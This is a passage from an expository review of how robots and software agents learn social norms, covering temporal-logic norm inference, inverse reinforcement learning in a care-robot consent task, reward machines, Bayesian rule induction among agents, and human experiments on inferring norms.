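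Papadopoulos and Vouros describe another method, Uncertainty-Aware ICRL, that models two kinds of uncertainty separately. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge and shrinks with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness and does not. The method handles randomness by learning a distribution of future outcomes, so its aleatoric uncertainty appears to concern what happens after an action, such as a trolley skidding on a wet floor. A learner would need a separate way to represent disagreement among carers about whether trolleys belong in the lounge.

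## Temporal norms and inverse reinforcement learning in a care-robot test

A learner can check whether a ban on trolleys in the lounge is being obeyed by looking at where the trolley is, but other norms depend on what happened earlier. For example, a carer may help a resident to wash only if the resident has already agreed. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue that standard IRL cannot learn norms like this one, and propose that a robot should infer them as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

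The test case is a robot that looks after a sick person and should give care if and only if the person's last signal was consent. At each time step, the person consents with probability 0.1, withdraws consent with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The person's wishes change only when they signal. At each step the robot can give care or not. The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step (careGiven), whether the person is currently consenting (consentGiven), and whether they are currently withdrawing consent (consentWithdrawn). It does not record past signals.

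### The consent norm in LTL

Kasenberg and colleagues write the norm as follows:

G( (consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)) )

The symbols →, ∧ and ¬ mean "if ... then", "and" and "not". The other three operators concern time:

- G A means that A is true now and at every later step.
- X A means that A is true at the next step.
- A U B means that B is true now or at some later step, and that A is true at every step until then.

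Since careGiven describes the previous action, "X careGiven" means the robot gives care now. In words, whenever the person consents, the robot gives care until they withdraw consent, and whenever they withdraw it, the robot gives no care until they consent again.

The formula does not quite match the instruction. It requires nothing before the first signal, so a robot could satisfy it while giving care to somebody who had never agreed. Also, U holds only if its right-hand side eventually becomes true, so the formula would be false for a person who consents and never changes their mind, even if the robot did everything right. This second problem does not matter in the test, where signals keep arriving, but it would in a care home.

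A program can convert any LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the facts at each time step and updates its state. For the consent norm, the state mainly has to record the last signal.

| Step | Signal | Automaton's memory | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no signal yet | either |
| 2 | consent | consent | care |
| 3 | none | consent | care |
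| 4 | withdrawal | withdrawal | no care |
| 5 | none | withdrawal | no care |

The person gives no signal in steps 3 and 5, but the required actions differ because the automaton records what happened earlier. The robot combines the automaton with its model of the task to form a product MDP, in which each state pairs a state of the world with a state of the automaton. The best action then depends only on the current combined state, so ordinary planning methods work again. Each formula has its own automaton, which stores only as much history as that formula needs.

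### Searching for a formula

The method for learning formulas comes from *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017). It searches for a formula that the demonstrators satisfy much better than an agent acting at random would. A formula that every trajectory satisfies, for instance, explains nothing about the demonstrators, because random behaviour satisfies it equally well.

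The violation cost measures how well a formula fits a trajectory. It is the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from the trajectory for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Without this discounting, a care robot that forgets to give care on three occasions has a cost of 3. A formula's score is the violation cost of the demonstrated behaviour minus that of random behaviour, so lower scores are better.

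Kasenberg and colleagues intend long violations to have a higher cost than short ones, but their measure does not always do this for the consent norm. Suppose a person withdraws consent and the robot keeps giving care for 20 steps, until the person consents again. Deleting the one step in which the person withdrew consent makes the trajectory acceptable, so the cost is only 1. A robot that stops when told to, but then gives unwanted care on three separate occasions, has a cost of 3. Counting the robot's wrong actions directly would avoid this problem.

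The search also favours short formulas, with length measured in symbols. It discards a formula only if another is both shorter and has a better score. Kasenberg and Scheutz use genetic programming, which starts with a random population of formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. They ran the search 20 times for each version of each task, with 50 generations of 100 formulas in each run.

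In the first task, the demonstrator tries to satisfy "G good", but attempts succeed only 1% of the time. When the learner scored formulas by what actually happened, it found "G good" in 2 of 20 runs and returned a formula that nobody could satisfy in the other 18. When it scored them by the demonstrator's actions, it found "G good" in all 20 runs. A norm learner should therefore take into account what people attempt, even when they fail.

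In the second task, a robot vacuum cleaner followed the norm G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which requires it to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. In every run, the search returned "the room is always clean" and a weaker version, in which the room must always become clean eventually, but never the original formula. Several norms can fit the same behaviour, as several rewards can. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that "always clean" describes the behaviour better, since it is shorter and leads to identical trajectories. But it would differ from the original norm in a house where somebody else might do the cleaning, because only the original requires the robot to vacuum.

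With action-based scoring, the search took about nine hours on average for this task, even though it has only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that IRL could probably learn suitable rewards for both tasks, and more quickly.

The consent norm would be much harder to find. It has 15 symbols, whereas the formulas that the search returned repeatedly had at most five. With three basic facts and the usual operators, there are about 1,500 five-symbol formulas that begin with G, and tens of trillions with 15 symbols. A run of the genetic search examines about 5,000 candidates. Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the consent task. They say that norm inference could find the norm in principle but would take a long time in practice.

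### Why inverse reinforcement learning failed

In each of 500 trials of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on the care-robot test, a planner that knew the norm demonstrated the right behaviour in 30 trajectories of 30 steps. The IRL algorithm inferred a reward function from these, and the resulting policy produced 30 new trajectories of the same length. In every trial, this policy acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of time steps, either by giving care without consent or by withholding care that the person wanted.

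Kasenberg and colleagues tested only the original IRL algorithm, which Ng and Russell published in 2000, but they consider their argument general. With an ordinary reward function, the best policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot respond to a signal that the state no longer includes.

The argument leaves out the robot's own previous action, which is part of the state. As long as the robot has acted correctly, that action shows what the last signal was. The robot could therefore follow the norm with a rule that uses only the current state.

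| Signal now | Care at the previous step | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | yes or no | care |
| Withdrawal | yes or no | no care |
| None | yes | care |
| None | no | no care |

This rule obeys the norm from the first signal onwards, but it is fragile because the robot would repeat an accidental mistake until the next signal. A reward of 1 for every action in the last column makes the rule optimal, and the paper's definition of IRL allows rewards that depend on both state and action. IRL can therefore handle the task as described.

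The failure probably came from how the experiment represented rewards. The learner treated each of the six states as a separate feature, so it could assign a reward to a state but not to an action in a state. In this task, the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance, so if giving care leads to better states on average, it does so from every state. The best policy is therefore either always to give care or never to give it, unless both actions are equally good. A robot following either policy ignores even the signals it can currently see and is wrong about half the time, which fits the reported results.

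Adding one bit of memory to record what the person currently wants would solve the problem, even with this limited kind of reward. The learner could then reward states in which the robot's last action matches the person's recorded wish. The wish stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9, so doing what the person wants would produce a match 90% of the time, compared with 10% for doing the opposite.

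*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, has a better example of the limit. The example is an abstract MDP with three states, but it has the same structure as a robot that shuttles between a kitchen and a dining room through a hallway. From the hallway, the robot must go on to the room it did not come from. The right exit therefore depends on where the robot was before, which cannot be determined from the current state or the previous action.

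No reward function over these three states can produce the right behaviour. A robot that always took the same exit would be wrong on every pass except perhaps the first. One that chose at random would be wrong half the time, and no rule without memory does better. IRL with a fixed state description therefore does have this limit, although the care-robot experiment does not demonstrate it.

### Norm inference where there is no norm

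Kasenberg and colleagues also tested norm inference on demonstrators who pursued rewards and followed no norm. In each of 50 trials, they gave every cell of a 4-by-4 grid a random reward. An agent that knew the rewards demonstrated the best policy in 30 trajectories of 30 steps each, with 20% of its moves going in an unintended direction. The learner had a proposition for each cell, such as "the agent is in the top left cell", and searched for formulas to explain the trajectories. It then planned its own behaviour with each of the best formulas.

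In many cases the learner earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues plot the individual results but give no average. The test probably favoured their method, because an agent in such a grid tends to go to a rewarding cell and stay near it, and a short formula like "always be in this cell" describes that behaviour well.

They interpret the result using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. This means predicting an object's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions, whether or not it really has them. In the same way, a learner can treat a demonstrator as following a norm because this predicts the demonstrator's behaviour well.

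That is reasonable if the aim is to copy the demonstrator, but a drawback if it is to find out what a group requires, because the learner will classify mere preferences as norms.

The two experiments tested the methods on different tasks, IRL only on the consent task and norm inference only on the grid. Kasenberg and colleagues did not test the remaining combination, IRL with demonstrators who pursue ordinary rewards, but accept that IRL works there.

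### Who supplies the memory

Kasenberg and colleagues anticipate the objection that a designer could add the person's current wish to the state. They reply that neither the robot nor its designers will know in advance which parts of the past matter, and that for a norm nobody has specified yet, knowing which history is relevant is virtually equivalent to knowing the norm. Recording everything would not solve the problem, because the robot would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from one occasion to another.

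This reply is partly right. A designer who doesn't know the norm about consent can still guess that the last answer to a request for it will matter, and could store the last answer to several kinds of request. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 20 such facts would multiply it by more than a million.

Norm inference also requires foresight, because someone has to define propositions such as consentGiven and the robot must be able to recognise them. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that IRL, too, usually relies on features a designer has chosen.

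They also consider a third possibility, in which a learner works out the memory it needs together with the reward. They argue that norm inference already does this through the automaton. They accept that other mechanisms could too, perhaps a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step, but they doubt that such a network would be interpretable enough for ethics. Since then, several researchers have built methods of this kind.

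Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine, an automaton whose transitions carry rewards. In the hallway example, their method would work as follows:

1. Compare what the demonstrator does in the same place after different histories. In the hallway, it goes to the dining room after the kitchen and to the kitchen after the dining room.
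2. Conclude that these two histories must lead to different memory states, because the demonstrator acts differently after them.
3. Find the smallest automaton that satisfies all such conditions, using a program that solves systems of yes-or-no constraints.
4. Combine this automaton with the MDP and use standard IRL to find the rewards.

The method provably finds a machine that explains the demonstrator's policy if the learner knows how the demonstrator acts after every history up to a certain length, which is the number of states times the square of the maximum number of memory states. For the hallway robot, with three places and two memory states, this is 12 steps. Much shorter histories can be enough. In a test where an agent patrolled four rooms in a fixed order, histories of 6 steps identified the machine, although the guarantee required 256.

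Observed behaviour does not always identify a single machine. In another test, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then a second, without passing through a forbidden third. The demonstrator acted at random both after succeeding and after breaking the prohibition, so the two outcomes could not be distinguished from its behaviour. More than 1,000 machines with up to four memory states fitted the data. The same problem could arise in norm learning wherever people carry on as usual after a violation.

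The 2025 method still needs a designer to label the states, such as by marking which cells belong to which room. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, learn the labels as well. In one simulated warehouse, a robot moved between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. From its behaviour alone, the method correctly separated the pickup point, the drop-off point, the danger zone and the ordinary floor, and recovered the automaton.

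This comes close to the learner that Kasenberg and colleagues doubted designers could specify in advance, because nobody tells it which places matter or what to remember. Even on a 4-by-4 grid, comparing all histories of up to 9 steps for the patrol task produced over 414 million pairs and took up nearly 25 gigabytes. An active version, which queries only the histories on which the remaining candidate machines differ most, needed 292,000 pairs and about half the computing time. Both versions assume that the learner can find out exactly how the demonstrator would act after a given history, but a robot in a care home would have to estimate this from limited observations. The learned labels also have no names, so a person would have to look at the map to see that one of them means "danger".

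Other methods infer several reward functions and work out when the demonstrator switches between them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to animal behaviour and found that it worked better than models without history. Their method adds a fixed window of past states to the current state, so the number of states grows as Kasenberg and colleagues warned. In a maze with 127 locations, a window of two gives 16,129 combined states.

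*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed window with a recurrent network, the mechanism that Kasenberg and colleagues mentioned. In one test, a simulated agent sometimes gave up on its goal, with a probability that rose by 15 percentage points for each barrier it met, up to 90%. The learner had no access to the number of barriers met, but the network's estimate of the agent's current goal followed that number closely. On recordings of ten thirsty mice in the 127-location maze, the model predicted behaviour better than the method of Ke and colleagues, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 on new data compared with −0.73.

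The worry about interpretability applies only to this model's rule for switching between reward functions, which is spread over tens of thousands of network parameters. The inferred reward functions themselves were easy to name, because the mice were seeking water, going home or exploring. But in the care-robot task, the switching rule is the norm, since it determines when giving care becomes right or wrong. A carer could read the two reward functions, "give care" and "leave alone", and still be unable to check whether the robot stops when somebody withdraws consent.

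*ILCL* keeps the rule readable by expressing it as a temporal logic formula. Like the 2017 method, it searches for formulas with a genetic algorithm, but the search is one side of a two-player game, as in other constraint-inference methods. The other side is a reinforcement learning agent that has to obey the formulas. Using this method, a robot learned a constraint on how to insert an object into a hole, then applied it to a tilted hole it had not seen before.

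These methods refute the claim that reward-based learning cannot handle norms that depend on past events, but they support the point that the right memory of those events still has to be found. Most of them also model one agent's goals, and none of the tests checked whether the learned structure was a norm that others demanded or just the demonstrator's plan.

### Rules that a robot can give as reasons

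Arnold and colleagues also object to relying on IRL for a reason that does not depend on memory. They argue that people judge an act partly by the agent's intentions, its reasons, the norms it was following and what it would have done in other circumstances. A robot among people therefore has to be able to explain its actions. If somebody asks a robot why it is standing in a queue, it might say that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work, but a learned preference for standing there provides neither answer.

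One norm can also cover behaviours that look different. One carer may respond to a patient in pain by calling a nurse, and another by hurrying to hold the patient's hand. An observer who only compares actions would see a contradiction, although both carers follow the norm of attending to someone in pain.

Arnold and colleagues are also concerned about correcting a robot that has learned the wrong thing. In their example, a shopper can buy a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to them, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Ignoring a small deduction for time spent in the shop, buying gives a reward of 30, and stealing gives 60 minus 100 times the probability of being caught. Stealing therefore gives the higher reward whenever this probability is below 30%. A robot that learns from such shoppers by IRL will learn to steal.

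Norm inference would not prevent this, because a formula that fits the behaviour of thieves well would describe stealing. Arnold and colleagues accept that the problem affects any learner that relies on observation, but they argue that a reward function is hard to correct through conversation, whereas people can read an explicit norm, object to it and replace it. They therefore propose a hybrid system in which explicit norms limit what a reward-seeking agent may do.

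The argument for explicit norms is stronger than the argument from memory, because better IRL algorithms do not automatically make rewards easier to discuss. But a learned formula is only a hypothesis about why people act as they do, and a robot that accurately reports its formula could still give the wrong reason. The agent that learned from the vacuum cleaner would have said that the room must be clean, when the norm was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. An owner who heard this could at least correct it in one sentence.

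## Bayesian inference of rules shared by several agents

Most methods for learning temporal norms learn from one demonstrator at a time, so they cannot distinguish a rule that binds everybody from one agent's own plan. Other methods learn from a whole group, on the assumption that its members share norms but not desires. They use Bayesian inference, starting with a prior, the probability of each possible norm before any observation. They multiply it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if that norm exists, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

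### Ten diners and their trays

Suppose a visitor to a canteen wants to know whether diners have to return their trays. If there is a norm, 90% of diners return them. If there isn't, only the tidy ones do, say 30%. A diner who returns a tray multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. This is weak evidence, because that diner may just be tidy. Ten diners who all return their trays multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, since ten strangers would rarely all be tidy by chance. A diner who leaves a tray divides the odds by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7, so the norm remains possible, whereas a single violation would rule out a hard constraint.

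The calculation assumes that the visitor knows how much tastes vary. If the visitor instead has no idea how common tidiness is in this canteen and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the probability that ten diners in a row return their trays is 1/11 without a norm and 0.35 with one. Seeing all ten do so now multiplies the odds of a norm by only 3.8, because the diners in this canteen may simply be tidy.

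A group therefore provides strong evidence only if its members have different desires. If some diners are rushing to a meeting, some have small children with them and some would happily sit for another hour, they are unlikely to all enjoy returning trays, but a single norm explains why they all do it.

### How people separate norms from desires

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong tested whether people reason in this way. Their 200 American participants read two stories, each about an actor who might break a norm and a judge who might object. In the first, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the second, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy either asks Avery to pick it up or says nothing.

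Tan and Ong compared three models of what people assume about norms:

- In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly.
- In the joint effect model, norms and desires both affect actions, but norms do not change desires.
- In the desire mediation model, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want.

They also tried one model without norms and one without desires. Some participants supplied the models' input probabilities, such as how likely Bailey is to return the tray if the norm exists but Bailey doesn't want to. After each action, others judged how likely the norm was to exist. The table shows the correlation between these judgments and the models' estimates, where 1 is a perfect match.

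| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants thought the norm was less likely to exist after the actor broke it, and more likely again if the judge then objected. The three full models reproduced both changes. People evidently combine what they learn from individuals in different roles, which a learner that fits a reward function to one demonstrator's behaviour cannot do.

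Tan and Ong prefer the fully connected model, which has the highest average correlation (0.939, compared with 0.931 and 0.905). The correlations are weak support for it, because in the tray story it came last of the three and did only as well as the model with no norms. Each correlation also seems to rest on only about eight average judgments. Better support comes from the participants' other answers, in which they expected a norm to change what people want, and also to change what people do even when their desires stay the same.

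Many participants were sure that both norms existed before they saw anybody act, so the stories mainly tested how people revise their beliefs about familiar norms. *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar ones. Its participants watched groups of cartoon characters cross the bottom of a screen, either in a straight line or by jumping. In one experiment, participants put the probability of a norm of moving in a straight line at 32% when one character in four moved that way, 57% when two did, 75% when three did and 85% when all four did. The probability they gave that a character wanted to move in a straight line rose less, from 55% to 74%.

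The joint effect model, which Duan and colleagues call the independent effect model, predicted these judgments best. Duan and colleagues suggest that people do not expect a new norm to have shaped anyone's desires yet. This is plausible, but the experiment had only 32 participants. The characters also gave nothing up by moving in a straight line, and nobody objected to the jumpers, so participants saw only how common each behaviour was. They may have inferred a norm partly because they were asked about one.

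### Sixty-eight candidate rules

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built software agents that infer explicit rules from one another's behaviour. The agents live in a Markov game, an MDP in which several agents act at once, each with its own reward function. An agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it eats. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Any agent can clean the river. Each agent has its own territory, and its appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

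The learner considers 68 possible rules, of which 31 are prohibitions and 37 are obligations. A prohibition names an action and a result that the action must not have, such as moving to a cell that holds an apple in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps. Oldenburg and Tan generated the list by systematically combining features and thresholds, so it includes many near-duplicates and some absurd rules, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

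The learner then works as follows:

1. Give every rule a prior probability of 0.05.
2. For each rule, work out how valuable each action would be to each agent if that rule were the only one in force.
3. Calculate the likelihood of what the agents did, assuming that they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value.
4. Raise the rule's probability if the behaviour is more likely with the rule than without it, and lower it otherwise.
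5. Repeat after every time step, and obey any rule whose probability reaches 0.95.

The 68 rules could form about 300 billion billion different sets, far too many to compare, so the learner updates each rule separately.

In this model, breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1, equal to the reward for an apple. Suppose an agent can step either onto an apple in a neighbour's territory or onto an empty cell, ignoring the small penalty for moving and anything that happens later. Without the rule, the agent chooses the empty cell with probability 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27. With the rule, the penalty cancels the apple's reward, so the probability is 0.5. Seeing an agent pass up the apple therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 1.86, and seeing one take it multiplies them by 0.68.

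After the learner sees agents pass up ten apples, the rule's probability rises from 5% to 96%. Which agents passed them up makes no difference, because the learner assumes that the same rules bind all of them. It also assumes that the agents already know the rules for certain, and it can see everything they do. The learner needs a good model of the agents' rewards, so it would not solve the problem of the carers and the noisy television.

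### What the newcomer learned

In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. The table gives averages over 13 runs of 300 steps.

| Steps | Share of the five norms learned | Share of accepted rules that were real norms |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

Oldenburg and Tan contrast this speed with the millions of steps needed by model-free methods, which learn by trial and error from rewards and punishments, without a model of how the world works. Their learner was fast, but it started with a model of the environment and a list of possible rules that included all the correct ones.

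By the end, the newcomer had accepted about four real norms and nine false ones. Some of the false ones were harmless because they followed from real norms. For example, an agent that must clean the river when it is 30% dirty must also clean it at 40%. The newcomer accepted both rules as norms because it updated the probability of each rule separately, so accepting one did not make the other less probable.

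Other false rules were more serious. The cleaners kept the river from getting more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was dirtier than that. If the cleaners ever left, a newcomer who believed this would stand still once the river passed that level.

The newcomer also missed a real norm, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples, and still gave it an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, which the newcomer wrongly took as evidence against the norm. Scoring agents by what they attempt, as Kasenberg and Scheutz did for temporal formulas, might prevent this mistake.

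### Rules that last and rules that agents invent

Oldenburg and Tan simulated groups of six agents with limited lifespans to test whether norms would survive. Whenever an agent died, it was replaced by a newcomer with the same role and a prior of 0.05 for every rule. Three experienced agents supplied the norms at the start. Every ten steps, the agents in these simulations drew a new set of rules to obey, with each rule's chance of selection equal to the probability they assigned it. A rule did not have to reach a probability of 0.95 before they could obey it.

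The prohibition on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, whereas the obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. All six agents demonstrated the prohibition, but only two agents held each role, so a new cleaner could learn its duties only from the one other cleaner.

The random draws made this worse. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of an obligation that takes 30 steps to fulfil. It has to draw the obligation three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.8³ ≈ 51%. Otherwise it abandons the task and goes back to collecting apples. Other agents then see less compliance and become less sure of the obligation, so they abandon it more often too. An agent that kept to a task once it had started would probably preserve more obligations.

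In another experiment, three learners started with no norms and still came to agree on some. Each learner followed rules that it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence that the rules did exist. In 6 of the 13 runs, the learners came to believe that nobody may move while facing east, and in 8 that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. (Oldenburg and Tan report these results as 0.46% and 0.61%, but they must be proportions, because a single run is 7.7% of 13.)

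Agents can create a useful convention this way without a leader. However, the assumption that norms are shared can also mislead a group of learners, because agents that copy each other's guesses do not provide independent evidence. If several robots that learned this way worked in the same care home, they could convince one another of a rule that no resident or carer had wanted.

### Rebukes as evidence

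The agents in the orchard never punished one another. Oldenburg and Tan point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to obey it. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) had already described a learner that uses sanctions as evidence, along with compliant behaviour and violations.

Their agents travel through a network of places. The possible norms require or forbid visiting a place at some point, or visiting it after another place. For each one, the learner keeps the odds that the norm exists, compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all:

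new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norms)

It makes this update twice for each journey, once for the route and once for any rebukes. The likelihood of a route depends on the plans travellers could have used to reach their goal. The likelihood of a rebuke depends on three probabilities the designer chooses: that somebody notices a violation, that they then punish it, and that somebody punishes a traveller for reasons unrelated to any norm, such as malice.

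Suppose travellers can reach a station through a park or a market, and take each route equally often if both are allowed. If a norm forbids the park, 90% of travellers obey it and the other 10% choose as before. Somebody notices half of all violations and punishes 40% of those they notice, and 1% of journeys lead to a rebuke for unrelated reasons.

| Observation | Factor from the route | Factor from the response | Effect on the odds of the norm |
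|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the market, no rebuke | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Goes through the park, no rebuke | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Goes through the park, rebuke | 0.1 | 20.8 | 2.1 |

A violation followed by a rebuke supports the norm slightly more than a compliant journey does. This matches the human judgments about Bailey and Casey, where an objection offset some or all of the doubt that the violation had caused. But the effect depends on how often people in the group rebuke each other for unrelated reasons. If 10% of journeys lead to an unrelated rebuke, the factor of 20.8 falls to 2.8, and a violation followed by a rebuke becomes evidence against the norm.

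The learner treats all rebukes as the same signal, so one rebuke supports every norm that the traveller could have just broken. It also cannot always distinguish norms that have the same effect. If the park and the market are the only two routes, a ban on the park and an obligation to use the market predict the same journeys. Cranefield and colleagues report that their learner can follow the norms after relatively few observations, and that it outperforms earlier methods designed mainly for either violations or compliance.

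In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2023), Vinitsky and colleagues use sanctions differently. Oldenburg and Tan describe the method as largely model-free, with agents learning to punish in accordance with public signals. It needs far more experience, but the designer does not have to list the possible norms in advance.

### Which group a rule covers

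The learners described so far find rules that apply to everybody or to roles the designer has listed. A newcomer often also has to work out whom a rule applies to, like the robot that sees that residents stay out of the medicine room but staff do not. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) studies how people do this.

They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. They then played a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants had to decide whether the rule also applied to the other group.

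A Bayesian learner can use the size principle to infer whom a rule covers. Under this principle, the narrowest rule that fits the examples gains support with every new example. If Glerks are 20% of the population, a randomly chosen violator has a 20% chance of being a Glerk if the rule covers everyone, and a 100% chance if it covers only Glerks. Each Glerk violator therefore multiplies the odds of the narrow rule by 5, and four multiply the odds by 625. If Glerks are 80% of the population, four Glerk violators multiply the odds by only 2.4.

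| Size of the group with the violators | Support for the narrow rule from four examples | Answers that limited the rule to that group | Answers that applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 | 54% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 | 45% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 43% | 48% |

(The last two columns do not add up to 100%, partly because participants also judged a visitor to the island.)

The adults' answers changed in the direction that the size principle predicts, as Partington and colleagues had expected. They were arguing against a common view in psychology that people automatically assume a rule applies only within a group. Such a bias would have produced the same answers in every row.

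However, the changes were much smaller than the calculation implies. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may be biased towards inclusive rules. Such a bias cannot be the whole explanation if the shares of answers reflect probabilities, because participants would have needed prior odds of about 530 to 1 against the narrow rule in the first row but only about 3 to 1 in the last. Perhaps participants did not treat the four examples as a random sample, since the experimenters had obviously chosen them.

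The same study tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight used group sizes as evidence, but those aged five and six applied the rule to everyone regardless of group size.

A robot that used the size principle would have to account for how its examples were selected. If carers rebuked residents in public but colleagues in private, the robot would see only residents being rebuked. It would wrongly conclude that the rule applies only to residents, and would grow more confident of this with each rebuke it saw.

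### The dispute over priors

All these learners need a prior. Olson and Forbus, who use Dempster-Shafer theory to learn norms from testimony, hold that priors over other people's normative beliefs cannot be justified. A belief function does not need a prior, because it can start with the interval [0, 1], with all support uncommitted. It can also distinguish ignorance from conflicting evidence, whereas a single probability of 0.5 could mean either.

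A probability distribution over the endorsement rate, the share of the group that holds the norm, can distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly split evidence as well as a belief function can, just as the distribution over the carers' use of the lounge did. The usual choice is the Beta distribution. A learner can start with Beta(1,1), which treats all rates as equally likely, then add 1 to the first parameter for each yes and 1 to the second for each no. After 50 of each, it has Beta(51,51). Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.05.

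This answers the complaint about what probabilities can express, but not the one about justification, because Beta(1,1) is itself a prior over other people's normative beliefs, and not a neutral one. If a group counts as having a norm when at least 90% of its members endorse it, Beta(1,1) gives this a probability of 10% before any evidence, whereas Beta(0.5,0.5), another standard choice for a learner that knows nothing, gives it 20%. The probabilities rise to 69% and 86% after ten people in a row say they endorse the norm, and both are above 99.9% after a hundred.

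The prior has a similar effect in the orchard, where seeing an agent pass up an apple multiplies the odds of the rule by 1.86.

| Prior probability of the rule | Passed-up apples needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 16 |

A badly chosen prior therefore matters most to a newcomer with little evidence. It also has a permanent effect where two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, as long as the corridor is open, a robot that watches carers avoid the lounge will favour a ban over a dislike, or the reverse, about as strongly as it did at the start.

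Cranefield and colleagues give every norm the same prior odds and look only for the norms with the highest posterior odds, so the prior does not affect the ranking. It still affects whether the top-ranked norm is more likely than no norm at all.

Belief functions require assumptions that serve much the same purpose as those in Bayesian inference. Someone must decide how reliable each source is. Dempster's rule also requires independent sources, and the weighted average that Sarathy and colleagues use requires a weight for new evidence. With a weight of 0.2, the first yes moves the interval from [0, 1] to [0.2, 1], and its centre from 0.5 to 0.6. The mean of a Beta(2,2) prior also moves from 0.5 to 0.6 after one yes, and the weight of 0.2 is no easier to justify than that prior. If the agent uses the centre of the interval to decide what to do, it treats complete ignorance as even odds, as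 a Bayesian with a prior centred on 0.5 would.

Bayesian inference requires more assumptions than belief functions do, because its likelihoods depend on a model of what people would do both with and without the norm. This model lets the learner give more weight to behaviour that goes against people's own interests. Belief functions do not need this model, but someone has to decide how much support each act provides.

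Priors can also come from data. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that large language models could supply them, and surveys like those Malle and colleagues ran could too. Researchers could test such a prior by checking how often the norms to which it assigns high probability exist in new groups. A prior that passed would have the kind of justification that Olson and Forbus find missing, though only for groups similar to those tested.

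## Game-playing agents that combine reward with learned or written norms

A newcomer that has inferred a norm must still do its job while following it. Arnold and colleagues proposed that explicit norms should limit what a reward-seeking agent may do, and two research groups have tested related designs in the arcade game Pac-Man. In both designs, one component pursues points and another represents the norm. One group has its agent learn the norm from demonstrations, and the other writes the norm in a formal logic.

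Pac-Man moves through a maze and earns 10 points for each of the 97 dots it eats. It gains 500 points for clearing the maze, loses 500 if either of the two ghosts catches it, and loses 1 at every step. If it eats either of the two power pellets, the ghosts become scared for a while, and it can then eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is about 2,170, or 1,370 without eating any ghosts.

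The norm in these experiments is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Obeying it can mean giving up 800 points, so an agent that maximises only its score has an incentive to break it.

### Two policies and a switch

In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues train two policies and a program that switches between them.

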